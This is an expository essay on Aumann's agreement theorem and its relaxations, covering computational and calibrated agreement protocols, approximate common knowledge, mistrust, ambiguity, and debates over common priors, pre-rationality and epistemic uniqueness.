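A short conversation is little use if the participants can't compute what to say. If 10,000 yes-or-no facts describe a state of the world, there are 2^10,000 possible states, too many for anyone to list a prior probability for each. Aaronson therefore asks whether people with limited computing power could imitate the conversation.

In Aaronson's procedure, Alice estimates her posterior by sampling states that fit what she knows and averaging the answers in those states. To interpret Bob's messages, she also has to imagine what he would consider possible in each of those states, what she would consider possible in each of the states he might imagine, and so on, with one level for every message in the conversation. Both people add a little random noise to the numbers they announce so that small sampling errors don't change what a message means. For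 the procedure to succeed, a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows the true state and reads the whole conversation, should barely be able to tell the pair from perfect Bayesians.

The procedure requires each person to be able to work out the answer in any given state, and to draw random states from either person's initial posterior, whatever information that person might have. Aaronson finds only the assumption that Alice can sample from Bob's posterior as well as her own debatable. He defends it by pointing out that people do something similar whenever they use what they know to guess what someone else is thinking.

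The amount of computing does not grow with the number of facts, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). If ε and δ are both 1/2, the conversation needs at most 16 messages, and "agreement" means only that the estimates are within 50 percentage points of each other half the time. Even then, the procedure would have to use those two abilities more than 2^36,864 times, a number with over 11,000 digits. This is partly because the imagined states multiply at every level, and partly because the reasoners cannot directly imagine states that fit the conversation so far. They must generate huge numbers of states and keep the few that fit.

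Aaronson expects better methods to reduce the computation required, and he argues that real people have some ability to imagine states that fit what they have just heard. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that the common prior is the more doubtful assumption. His limit on the number of messages is good support for the claim that communication is not a major barrier. His support for the claim about computation is weaker, because he shows that the work need not grow with the amount people know, but not that anyone could actually do it.

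### Replacing the common prior with a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) keeps Aaronson's limit on messages but drops the common prior. Its example is a doctor working with a machine learning model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the two take turns giving a probability for a new case until their numbers are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

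Instead of sharing a prior, the doctor and the model must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. If the doctor's estimate in a given round is 40% and the model's next estimate is 70%, the event should happen on 70% of the days with that exchange in that round. The same must hold for every other pair of estimates, in every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model. Unlike a prior, this condition can be checked by anyone with a long enough record of the conversations and outcomes.

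Calibrated replies bring the two together because each disagreement makes the predictions more accurate. On the days in the example, a prediction of 40% has an average squared error of 0.30, and one of 70% has an error of 0.21. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 gap between them. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so large gaps cannot last for many rounds.

Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties are conversation-calibrated over a long enough series of days, then on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. The paper also covers conversations about several quantities at once, and those in which each party names only the action it thinks best, such as a treatment. In the last case, agreement means that each party considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best one.

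| What the two parties exchange | Limit on rounds | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| Estimates of d quantities | d/(ε²δ) | 10,000 for ten quantities |
| Recommended actions only | 1/(εδ) | 100 |

The limit for actions does not depend on how many quantities affect the choice. The results also extend to larger groups, where the number of times each member must speak does not grow with the group's size.

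Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for making any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. No such method exists for the doctor, so she has to meet the condition herself. She would probably fail it if she always moved only five points towards the model.

When forecasts are repeated and their outcomes become known, people can therefore reach agreement without a common prior or the enormous calculations in Aaronson's simulation. But Alice and Bob are considering a question that comes up only once, so they have no past cases to show how often useful quantum computers arrive when he says 5% and she replies 90%. Collina and colleagues also have a version of their theorem for a single conversation, with limits of the same form, but it requires two Bayesians who share a correct prior.

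## Common knowledge and the theorem's unstated assumptions

Aumann's theorem requires perfect common knowledge of both posteriors, which people rarely have. Bob may have misheard Alice's number, or Alice may be only fairly sure that he was listening. The theorem can still bear on real disputes, because when common knowledge of the posteriors is only slightly imperfect, they can differ only slightly. But the proof also relies on common knowledge of other things, such as how each person reasons, and doubts about those can leave people much further apart.

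### When posteriors are almost common knowledge

A disagreement can be very large and still survive far more levels of mutual knowledge than the three in the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 9. Suppose a computer picks a positive whole number, with each number one-ninth as probable as the one before it. Alice learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains the number. Bob learns whether it is 1 and, if not, which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on contains it. Each estimates the probability that the number is odd. The smaller number in each of Alice's pairs is odd and nine times as probable as the larger, so she always says 90%. The smaller number in each of Bob's pairs is even, so he says 10%, unless the number is 1, when he says 100%.

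If the number is 101, the two posteriors are mutual knowledge to 99 levels but differ by 80 percentage points. The 99 levels have little effect because each person considers two numbers possible and assigns 90% probability to the smaller one, which is one step closer to 1, where Bob's posterior would be different.

In 1989, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better measure, called common p-belief. Under the definition in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025), a person p-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. The event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone does, and so on without end.

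As with common knowledge, a single check can replace the endless list. The check is whether some set of states, including the true one, meets two conditions in each of its states: everyone gives the set a probability of at least p, and everyone p-believes the event. In the example, no such set exists for any p above 10%. If the number is 101, Bob gives 101 a probability of only 10%, so the set must include 100. If it were 100, Alice would give 100 only 10%, so the set must include 99. This continues down to 1, where the second condition fails because Bob's posterior is 100%.

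Monderer and Samet proved that if two people with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, reduced the limit to 1 − p. When p is 95%, the largest possible gap is 5 percentage points rather than 10. When p is 100%, the posteriors must be equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

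The proof is close to Aumann's. Let C be the set found by the check, and let x be μ(A | C). Now take all the states in which Alice gives C a probability of at least p. They form whole cells of her partition, and her posterior is the same in all of them. This larger collection contains C, and C makes up at least a fraction p of its probability. Her posterior is therefore an average in which x has a weight of at least p. The rest of the average can be anything from 0 to 1, so her posterior must lie between

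px and px + (1 − p)

The same argument puts Bob's posterior in the same interval, which has a width of 1 − p.

Neeman also gives an example that reaches this limit. A simpler one is a raffle with 100 tickets, where Alice learns whether the winning number is above 95 and Bob learns nothing. If the number is 95 or below, Alice gives "above 95" a probability of 0 and Bob gives it 5%. Alice is certain that the number is between 1 and 95, and Bob gives this a probability of 95%, so their posteriors are common 95%-belief even though they differ by exactly 5 points.

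### Rough estimates and noisy messages

Exact posteriors are awkward to work with when evidence varies continuously, as temperature does, because the probability that someone's posterior is exactly 60% is usually zero. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proposes a measure that also covers these cases.

They call an event (δ,ε)-common knowledge on a set of states B if it meets two conditions. First, for each person, there must be a set of states that she can always tell apart from the rest and that differs from B only in states whose total probability is at most δ times that of B. Second, the event must hold throughout B, except in a part with at most a fraction ε of B's probability. When δ and ε are both zero, this is ordinary common knowledge.

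If two people's posteriors are (δ,ε)-common knowledge in this sense, and 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1, the posteriors differ by at most

(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ)

With δ and ε both at 1%, the limit is about 3 percentage points. At 5% each, it is about 14.

The theorem also applies when each person knows only roughly what the other thinks. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's probability is between 60% and 70% and that Bob's is between 20% and 30%. At least one of Aumann's other premises must then be false, because together they imply that the two ranges overlap.

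Pawlowitsch and colleagues show how to convert a slightly weaker form of common p-belief into their terms. If p is 95%, δ and ε are both about 5.3%, and their formula gives a limit of 15 points, while Neeman's gives 5. The new result is therefore useful mainly because it applies more widely.

It also leads to a limit for conversations in which messages arrive with random errors. Two people repeatedly tell each other their current estimates of a quantity, and each estimate reaches the listener with some noise added. In the long run, the average squared gap between their estimates is at most

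2 × √(variance of the noise × variance of the quantity)

The variance, which measures how widely something spreads around its average, is 1/4 for an event with a prior of 50%. If the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the formula limits the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) to 10 points. The real gap may be much smaller, since this is only an upper limit. The limit depends on the size of the noise but not on the pattern of the errors.

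Even small departures from Aumann's premises can sometimes overturn his conclusion, though. In *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, Bach and Perea give each person a ranked list of priors. A person uses a lower-ranked prior only after seeing something to which every higher-ranked prior gave a probability of zero. They show that if two people's lists differ slightly at a single level, however far down, the two can have common knowledge of completely opposed posteriors. But a difference far down the list matters only after events that both people had treated as impossible.

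### Four things that people must also commonly know

Common p-belief relaxes common knowledge of the posteriors and keeps the rest of Aumann's model. Lederman identifies four assumptions that the proof uses but the usual statement of the theorem omits. For each, he constructs an example in which the assumption is true but not common knowledge. The people in his examples share a prior, conditionalize correctly and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, yet their posteriors differ.

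| What people must commonly know | Lederman's example | Their posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Which prior they share | Evens and Odds | 1/2 and 1/3 |
| That each of them conditionalizes | Arnheim and Diotima | 1/3 and 1/2 |
| That whoever knows something knows that she knows it | Clarisse and Walter | 1/2 and 5/8 |
| That each of them updates only on truths | Yes and Maybe | 0 and 1/2 (with an even prior) |

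Arnheim and Diotima's case uses a fair six-sided die. Arnheim learns whether the roll is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Diotima learns whether it is at most 2. The event is a roll of 1 or 6.

| Roll | Arnheim's posterior | Diotima's posterior | What conditionalization would give Diotima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Suppose the roll is 1. Diotima considers 1 and 2 equally probable, so her posterior of 1/2 is correct, and so is Arnheim's 1/3. After a higher roll, she would have mistakenly given too much weight to a 6 and still said 1/2. Each posterior is the same whatever the roll, so both are common knowledge.

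Neither of them has reasoned badly, but Arnheim cannot rule out that the roll was a 3, in which case Diotima would have reasoned badly. If she always conditionalized, he could infer from her probability of 1/2 that the roll was 1 or 2, and he would move to 1/2 too. As things are, he learns nothing from her probability.

The example depends on the mistaken posterior being exactly 1/2. If the error would have given Diotima any other number, Arnheim could have inferred from her 1/2 that she was right. Lederman concedes that his finite examples feel artificial. He also accepts that this one cannot show that people with common knowledge of each other's rationality may disagree, at least if rationality requires conditionalizing. His other three examples allow for that possibility, depending on what else rationality requires.

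Sharing a prior, for instance, does not imply knowing which prior it is. The usual argument for a common prior, that rational people with the same evidence should hold the same beliefs, shows at most that they share one. Two physicists with the same training could have identical priors without either knowing what probability that prior gives to an untested theory. Lederman adds an example in which Leo and Ulrich have common knowledge that they share a prior and that their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/2, but not of which prior they share. He uses these cases to defend uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude, against the objection that rational people visibly disagree.

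In a model with information partitions, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. This sometimes fails for knowledge gained by sight. Clarisse looks at a distant rectangle and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 centimetres. If it measures 10 by 10, she can rule out 11 by 10.5, but not 10.5 by 10.5. If it were 10.5 by 10.5, she could not rule out 11 by 10.5. So she knows that the rectangle is not 11 by 10.5, but she does not know that she knows it.

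The sets of rectangles she considers possible therefore overlap, so they cannot be added up as separate cells, as Aumann's proof requires. Clarisse's posterior for one particular set of rectangles is always 1/2, while Walter, who sees nothing, assigns that set a probability of 5/8. They would still disagree even if Clarisse did know exactly what she knew, as long as Walter could not be sure that she did.

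Even when people do update only on truths, others may not be able to assume this. In Lederman's last example, an agent called Yes is certain of a claim and another, called Maybe, is unsure. The claim is true, so Yes has made no mistake. But Maybe thinks Yes would have been just as certain if the claim were false, and so has no reason to update.

*Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (Hellman, 2013) shows that a form of agreement can hold without assuming that nobody updates on a falsehood. If a chain of beliefs about others' beliefs eventually leads to a state where everyone commonly believes that nobody is mistaken, two people cannot commonly believe that a bet between them favours both.

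### When the same words convey different evidence

Aumann's model also doesn't allow for misunderstandings. *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) shows that people who share a prior and hear the same statement can still form different beliefs because they interpret it differently.

In one of their examples, a central bank announces that the economy is "burgeoning". Suppose the economy added 400,000, 403,000 or 405,000 jobs last month, and two listeners, Alice and Bob, consider these equally probable. Alice would apply the word to the two lower figures, and Bob to the two higher ones. After the announcement, Alice therefore rules out 405,000 and Bob rules out 400,000. Alice now assigns a probability of 100% to the economy having added fewer than 404,000 jobs, while Bob assigns 50%. They disagree about an unambiguous question even though both updated correctly.

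This disagreement need not last if they understand each other's usage. When Alice says 100%, Bob can infer that the figure was not 405,000. He has already ruled out 400,000, so it must be 403,000, and he moves to 100% too. Halpern and Kets nevertheless find that people with a common prior can hold different beliefs even when they have received the same information and know that they have, unless that information is common knowledge. This undermines the argument that people who have had the same information must have a common prior.

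The trouble is worse when people don't notice the ambiguity. Halpern and Kets (2014), in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, mention a politician who makes a statement knowing that different groups of voters will understand it differently, while each group overlooks the other readings. If Bob assumes Alice uses "burgeoning" as he does, he will think she too should be unsure between 403,000 and 405,000. Her 100% will look like a mistake to him, and he may trust her next estimate less.

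### Disagreement from mistrust

Suppose that Alice and Bob both begin at 50% on some claim. Alice's evidence takes her to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Bob's evidence, which is independent of hers, takes him to 90%, or 9 to 1. When each fully trusts the other, they combine the two:

(1/4) × (9/1) = 9/4

Odds of 9 to 4 correspond to about 69%, so both should end up there.

Now suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that Bob's report is no better than a coin flip between "90%" and "10%". If his evidence is real, he says "90%" with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false. If it is a coin flip, he says it with probability 0.5 either way. Averaging the two cases, Alice expects to hear "90%" with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7/3 rather than 9:

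(1/4) × (7/3) = 7/12

This takes her to about 37%. If Bob is in fact reliable, knows that he is, and trusts Alice, he moves to 69% and stays there.

| Alice's initial probability that Bob's evidence is real | Her posterior after he says "90%" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 99% | 68% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 0% | 20% |

Repeating the numbers may not help. If an unreliable Bob would defend his opinion just as confidently, Alice learns nothing more when he says "69%". Their posteriors can then become common knowledge without becoming equal. Arnheim had the same problem with Diotima, but here it doesn't depend on a carefully chosen error, because an unreliable Bob behaves just like a reliable one.

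The exchange also makes Alice trust Bob less. She thought the claim was probably false, so she considered Bob less likely to say "90%" if he had good evidence than if he were flipping a coin. Her probability that his evidence is real falls from 50% to 34%. If he had said "10%", it would have risen to about 60%.

Stronger evidence can make the effect much larger. In *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, two people each consult a private source about a coin toss. Each source is right 99% of the time, but one indicates heads and the other tails. If the two people trusted each other completely, both would return to 50%. But each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is irrational and would insist on the opposite result whatever the evidence. After they compare estimates, each person's probability of being wrong rises only from 1% to 4.6%, while their probability that the other is irrational rises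 from 20% to about 93%.

Even if each began with only a 1% doubt about the other's rationality, the same calculation would leave one at about 33% for tails and the other at about 67%. By contrast, when posteriors are common 99%-belief and the rest of Aumann's model holds, Neeman's limit allows a gap of at most one percentage point. A small doubt about someone's rationality can therefore matter far more than a small doubt about what they said. This is because an error by one of the sources is also rare, so even a slight chance that the other person is irrational becomes a serious rival explanation for the clash.

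Complete trust has risks too. Hellman describes two traders who want to know whether a company's earnings will rise. They will rise only if a whole number, chosen at random from 1 to 9, is 4 or 9. The number is 2. One trader, Anne, correctly learns that it is between 1 and 4, so she puts the probability of a rise at 1/4. The other trader should learn that it is between 1 and 3, but a faulty device shows that it is between 4 and 6, so he puts the probability at 1/3.

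Each trader buys shares when the probability is at least 30% and sells otherwise, so Anne's partner buys from her. She knows he would not have bought if the number were between 1 and 3, so she concludes that it must be 4. The next day she wants to buy as well. Soon both are certain that earnings will rise, but they are wrong. Anne would have done better to allow that her partner might be mistaken.

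The approximate versions of Aumann's theorem are therefore a good guide when the main obstacle is communication. They are much less informative about experts who have argued for years, who usually know each other's opinions well but often doubt each other's judgment on the question in dispute. None of the limits on approximate common knowledge covers this doubt, and in the examples above it is enough to explain a large and lasting disagreement.

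Mistrust does not justify every such disagreement, however. Alice needs a reason to think that Bob's evidence may be worthless, and Bob needs a reason to be sure that it isn't. If he has no better grounds than she does for trusting his judgment, he should discount his evidence as heavily as she does, and both should end up at 37%. If they have the same information about his reliability and still assess it differently, their disagreement about the claim comes from their different priors about Bob.

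## Common priors and whether evidence permits only one rational opinion

If two people have the same information and both update correctly, any remaining disagreement comes from their priors. It shows that one of them is irrational only if rational people must start from the same prior. Economists call the claim that they must the common prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 and 1968 worked out how to analyse games whose players lack information about each other.

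### The case for a common prior

In his 1976 paper, Aumann credits Harsanyi with the argument that differences in people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defends the idea by contrasting probabilities with tastes. He argues that people ask experts for probabilities and criticise anyone whose wishes bias her estimates, whereas a taste in food can't be biased and it would make no sense to ask an expert what to like. Aumann concludes that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

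The comparison shows that probabilities, unlike tastes, can be better or worse, but not that only one set of them is best. Two people who both aim at the truth can still disagree about what a limited body of evidence indicates.

Aumann also defends the assumption on practical grounds, arguing that models without it rule out very little. In his example, two players with different priors can both expect to win 3 units in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. He accepts that such models are consistent but finds them uninformative. This is a good reason for economists studying the effects of information to assume a common prior, but it is not evidence that rational people have one.

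Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, mention a further argument that extends the betting argument for coherent credences to groups. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the drug works. An outsider could buy it for $60 from the pharmacologist at 60% and sell it for $75 to the one at 75%, making $15 whether or not the drug works. The pharmacologists are certain to lose that $15 as a group, but neither has accepted a certain loss of her own money, so the argument works only if they have some reason to protect their joint funds.

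### Objections from Morris and Gul

In a passage that Lederman quotes, Morris (1995) uses Aumann's theorem to argue against assuming a common prior. He argues that people with a common prior could never publicly disagree, even if they began with different information. People who seem rational often do publicly disagree, so he concludes that a theory that assumes a common prior will fail to explain important features of the world.

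Lederman's examples weaken this argument, because people with a common prior can publicly disagree if they lack common knowledge of how the others reason. Morris's conclusion is about how to model real people, so Aumann could accept it and still believe that perfectly rational people would share a prior.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) questions what the common prior assumption means. An economist may use a prior merely as a convenient way to describe people's current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. In that case nobody held the prior at any earlier time, and Gul says the claim that everyone held the same one is impossible to interpret. Alternatively, the prior may describe what people really believed at some earlier time. Gul considers this reading non-Bayesian and finds the assumption of a common prior problematic under it.

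In his reply the same year, Aumann repeated that the common prior assumption expresses the idea that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Cowen and Hanson explain that a prior need not refer to an earlier time, because it can be understood as what a person would believe if all she knew was that the true state was one of those in the model. This definition gives no reason why two people with so little information should believe the same thing.

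### Tracing priors back to their causes

Aaronson concluded from his work on conversations that the important question is where different priors come from. Cowen and Hanson argue that anyone who applies ordinary standards of rationality to a single person will find it hard to stop short of a common prior for everybody. Their argument has four premises:

1. A person's earlier and later selves should have the same prior.
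2. The reason is that the earlier self is the immediate cause of the later one.
3. Conception connects parents and children in the same way.
4. All humans have a common ancestor.

It follows that all humans should have the same prior.

Premise 1 is part of what conditionalization requires. If a person could rationally adopt a new prior every morning, almost any series of statements from her would count as rational. Premise 2 is much more doubtful, because a person has other reasons to keep the same prior. For instance, she is bound by her own earlier bets, but she does not normally have to pay her mother's.

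Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that most people reject the conclusion and think that rational priors can differ at conception. They respond that human DNA is far too small to contain detailed opinions on everything people later disagree about, so the environment must account for much of what people believe. But a short rule can define a prior. Each observer in Yudkowsky's urn example follows a one-sentence rule, such as "treat every proportion of red balls as equally probable", and their different rules lead them to different opinions about endless series of draws. A few inherited differences in how people learn could therefore produce disagreements on many subjects.

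The argument can also start from the causes of the different priors. Suppose the two pharmacologists trace theirs to their teachers, one of whom was a sceptic. They can condition on this fact. If they still differ, they can look for the cause of the remaining difference and condition on that too, and so on until no difference is left to explain.

But each pharmacologist has to use her existing prior to decide what the fact about the teachers indicates. If both think it is irrelevant to whether the drug works, they will stay at 75% and 60%. Aumann's model does not even allow people to learn which priors they have. A state in his model is a complete description of the world, so one that left someone's prior open would have to be split into several. Everyone's prior is therefore common knowledge from the start. To condition on having received one prior rather than another, a person needs a point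 of view from which her own prior is still uncertain.

### Hanson's argument about the origins of priors

Hanson (2006) constructs such a point of view in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. In his example, two astronomers know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open, and so infinite, or closed and finite. Suppose that one, Alice, has a prior of 80% for an open universe and the other, Bob, has a prior of 30%.

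Hanson imagines Alice before she has a prior, when she is still uncertain which priors nature will give her and Bob. He calls her probabilities at this imaginary stage her pre-prior. Bob has a pre-prior too, which may differ from hers. Hanson's main requirement, which he calls pre-rationality, is that a person's prior should be what she would get by conditioning her pre-prior on the priors that nature actually assigned. If q is Alice's pre-prior, this means that

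q(open | Alice gets 80% and Bob gets 30%) = 80%

The same rule applies if nature swaps the two priors:

q(open | Alice gets 30% and Bob gets 80%) = 30%

Now suppose Alice believes that, whatever the universe is like, nature was just as likely to have given her Bob's prior and Bob hers. Learning who got which prior would then give her no evidence about the universe, so the two probabilities above would have to be equal. They are 80% and 30%, so Alice cannot hold this belief and be pre-rational while her prior differs from Bob's.

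To keep her 80%, Alice has to believe that the process that gave her this prior was sensitive to the truth. If her pre-prior treats the two assignments as equally probable, it gives an open universe the average of 80% and 30%, which is 55%. By Bayes' rule, she must then think the actual assignment was more probable if the universe is open than if it isn't. The same calculation for Bob implies that he must think it was less probable if the universe is open.

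| | Probability of the actual assignment if the universe is open | Probability if it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice must believe | 73% | 22% |
| What Bob must believe | 27% | 78% |

Alice and Bob must also disagree about where their priors came from. Alice must think that an open universe made her over three times as likely to receive the prior that favours an open universe, while Bob must think that a closed universe made him almost three times as likely to receive his.

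Hanson argues that science gives people little support for such beliefs. If there is a gene for optimism, two siblings have the same chance of inheriting it, and neither is more likely to get it in a world where optimism is justified. Children also copy the assumptions of the adults around them, but standard theories give little reason to think that some children are better at choosing adults whose assumptions are true. If some children did learn more from the adults they observed, Hanson would count that as a difference in information.

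### Must people treat their own priors as the result of a lottery?

Hanson accepts that the stage is imaginary, since Alice never had beliefs before she had a prior. But he thinks people's beliefs about the origins of their priors should still matter. If someone strongly believed that fleas sing, and then found that the belief came from an experiment that had altered her brain, it would seem irrational to keep it.

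In that case, however, she can use everything else she knows about fleas and brains to judge the conviction, which she can't do if her whole prior is in question. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes Yudkowsky's view that people need not give up a prior just because a biased process produced it, since no belief rests on an infinite chain of unbiased steps. For example, evolution might have produced creatures that never learned from experience, like the observer who learned nothing from 99 green emeralds. Alice could ask how much weight those creatures' prior deserves, but she would need a prior of her own to answer.

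Pre-rationality also doesn't determine whether Alice should revise her prior or her beliefs about its origin when the two conflict. Her pre-prior must have come from somewhere too, so she could ask the same questions about a lottery that assigned pre-priors.

The argument also depends on Alice thinking a swap was possible. Suppose her pre-prior assigns 60% to an open universe, and she is certain she would have received a prior of 60% however she had grown up. Bob is equally certain that he would always have received 40%. Both are pre-rational, and neither thinks the truth about the universe influenced which priors they received, but they still disagree.

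Few people could believe that chance gave them every one of their attitudes. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest where a person knows that chance gave her an attitude, such as a cheerful temperament that her sister could just as easily have inherited. It is much weaker against differences in how people learn from evidence.

Cowen and Hanson raise a related problem for people who start out believing that they reason better than others. Suppose John and Mary each have a prior that they reason better than the other. John may even accept that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary the better reasoner. Cowen and Hanson object that experience, intelligence and education may help predict which of them is right, but the fact that one of them is "me" should not. They use this principle, called indexical independence, to question whether most disagreements are honest.

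### A test by betting

People cannot revisit a time before they had any evidence, but their present beliefs can show whether a common prior is possible. A finite model has a common prior exactly when no bet is commonly known to favour every party. *Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet, 1996) credits versions of this result to Morris, to Yossi Feinberg, and to Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring, and notes that it follows from a simple fact about the priors that fit each person's beliefs. The result answers much of Gul's objection. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) explicitly responds to doubts of this kind.

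The earlier example of the stranger can illustrate the test. Alice gives "an old man or a young woman" a probability of 1/2 whichever sex she learns. Suppose that Bob now has a different prior and gives it 2/3 whichever age he learns. He agrees to win $5 from Alice if it is true and to pay her $7 if it is false:

Bob expects (2/3 × $5) − (1/3 × $7) = $1

Alice expects (1/2 × $7) − (1/2 × $5) = $1

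Each would expect to gain $1 in every state, so it is common knowledge that both expect to gain. Their beliefs therefore cannot have come from a common prior.

The proof that a common prior rules out such bets closely resembles the proof of Aumann's theorem. If Alice expects to gain in each of her cells, her average gain under the common prior must be positive, and the same is true of Bob. But his gains are her losses, so the two averages sum to zero and cannot both be positive.

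The other half of the result says that if there is no common prior, such a bet must exist. Alice's present beliefs fix the relative probabilities of the states within each of her cells, but not how probable she originally thought the cells themselves were. Many priors therefore fit her beliefs, and many fit Bob's too. A prior that fits both is a common prior. If there is none, Alice's priors and Bob's are like two solid shapes without dents that do not touch, so a flat sheet can pass between them. The sheet's position gives a set of payments that looks profitable under all of Alice's priors and unprofitable under all of Bob's, so Alice should accept the payments and Bob should take the opposite side.

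Passing the test does not show that people started from the same prior. *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman 2012) gives an example equivalent to rolling an eight-sided die. One person's prior makes 7 and 8 each one and a half times as probable as any other number. The other's makes each number from 5 to 8 three times as probable as each number from 1 to 4. The first then learns whether the roll is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and the second learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. Each now considers the remaining numbers equally probable, as if both had started out believing the die was fair. They would have bet against each other before they learned anything, but afterwards no bet is commonly known to favour both.

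Samet gives another test for a common prior, based on what people expect each other to believe. In the four-sided die example, when the roll is 1, Bob's posterior is 1/3. Alice's expectation of his posterior is also 1/3, Bob's expectation of her expectation is 4/9, and the figures approach 1/2 as the two keep alternating. If the series begins with Alice's posterior, every figure is 1/2. Samet proves that a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, all such series approach the same value. When Alice and Bob consider the stranger, one series stays at 1/2 and the other at 2/3, so they have no common prior.

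Both tests require common knowledge, which limits their use on real people. If people have different priors that treat the same states as possible, their model can always be matched by one with a common prior, in which each person has the same knowledge as before and the same beliefs about the others' beliefs, up to any chosen finite level. So a finite number of questions about what two experts think, what each thinks the other thinks, and so on could not prove that they lack a common prior.

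### Why people trade

In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey used similar reasoning to prove the no-trade theorem. Suppose that traders who dislike risk have already made every exchange that benefits them all, and then receive private information. If they share a prior and it is common knowledge that they are all willing to make a further trade, none of them can expect to gain from it. For example, an offer to sell a share gives the buyer reason to suspect that the seller has bad news about the company. Once both sides account for what the other's willingness to trade reveals, neither expects to profit from its private information.

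People nevertheless trade shares and bet on elections, and some of this activity doesn't depend on disagreement. A farmer may sell her crop before the harvest because she wants a guaranteed income, an investor may sell shares because he needs cash, and a gambler may enjoy the risk. Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, also considers what happens when economists relax the theorem's assumptions of a common prior and common knowledge.

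A bet is only weak evidence of different priors. Cowen and Hanson note that economists can explain the same choices with almost any prior if they change how much a person values money under each outcome. For example, someone who bets on her own team may think it will probably lose but care more about having money to celebrate if it wins. A bet is stronger evidence when two experts stake a small amount on a question of fact, neither has anything to insure against, and each knows the other's probability and reasons.

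### Almost common priors

Whether people's beliefs fit a common prior exactly can depend on very small details. Hellman and Samet show that if two people's zigzag reaches every state and their partitions together have one more cell than there are states, a common prior exists whatever their posteriors are. With fewer cells, a slight change to one person's posterior can always remove any common prior they have. In the four-sided die example, Alice and Bob have four cells between them, so such a change could remove their common prior. If Bob could also distinguish a 1 from a 2 or 3, they would have five cells and would always have a common prior.

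Hellman shows that the consequences of losing a common prior are more gradual. He measures how far apart the closest priors that fit two people's beliefs are, and scales the result to give a number, δ, called the prior distance. It is zero when there is a common prior. In general, no bet can be commonly known to give each person an expected gain of more than

δ × the largest amount that could change hands

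If δ is 0.001 and neither person can afford to lose more than $100, they cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain more than 10 cents from a bet. Alice and Bob each expected to gain $1 from their bet on the stranger, in which at most $7 could change hands, so their prior distance must be at least 1/7.

This weakens the common complaint that a theory with different priors can explain anything. If people's priors are close, any publicly known disagreement between them about what a bet is worth must be small. Hellman also proves that learning more never increases the prior distance, and that after a limited number of additions to what people can tell apart, their beliefs must fit a common prior, though that prior need not match what any of them originally believed.

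### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers discuss a similar question without assuming that people are Bayesians. Defenders of uniqueness hold that a body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude toward a claim, and permissivists deny this. Under the Bayesian version of uniqueness in Lederman's paper, every fully rational person's probabilities must come from the same prior. Lederman connects this version with Timothy Williamson's idea of an evidential prior, which measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim.

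Uniqueness implies that fully rational people have a common prior, but people can have a common prior even if uniqueness is false. For instance, Lederman's similarly trained scientists might share a prior, while someone trained elsewhere has a different one without being irrational.

In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), Roger White argued for uniqueness with an example about a juror. Suppose the evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, and she knows this. She could study the evidence, or she could take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Either way, she would end up with a belief the evidence permits. If studying the evidence is no more likely than the pill to lead her to the truth, she has no reason to trust her conclusion.

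In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield replied for permissivists that people have standards for moving from evidence to belief and consider their own standards a good guide to the truth. If the evidence points to guilt by the juror's standards, she should expect the pill to mislead her half the time. She has a good reason to study the evidence herself, even if she accepts that somebody with other standards could rationally acquit the defendant.

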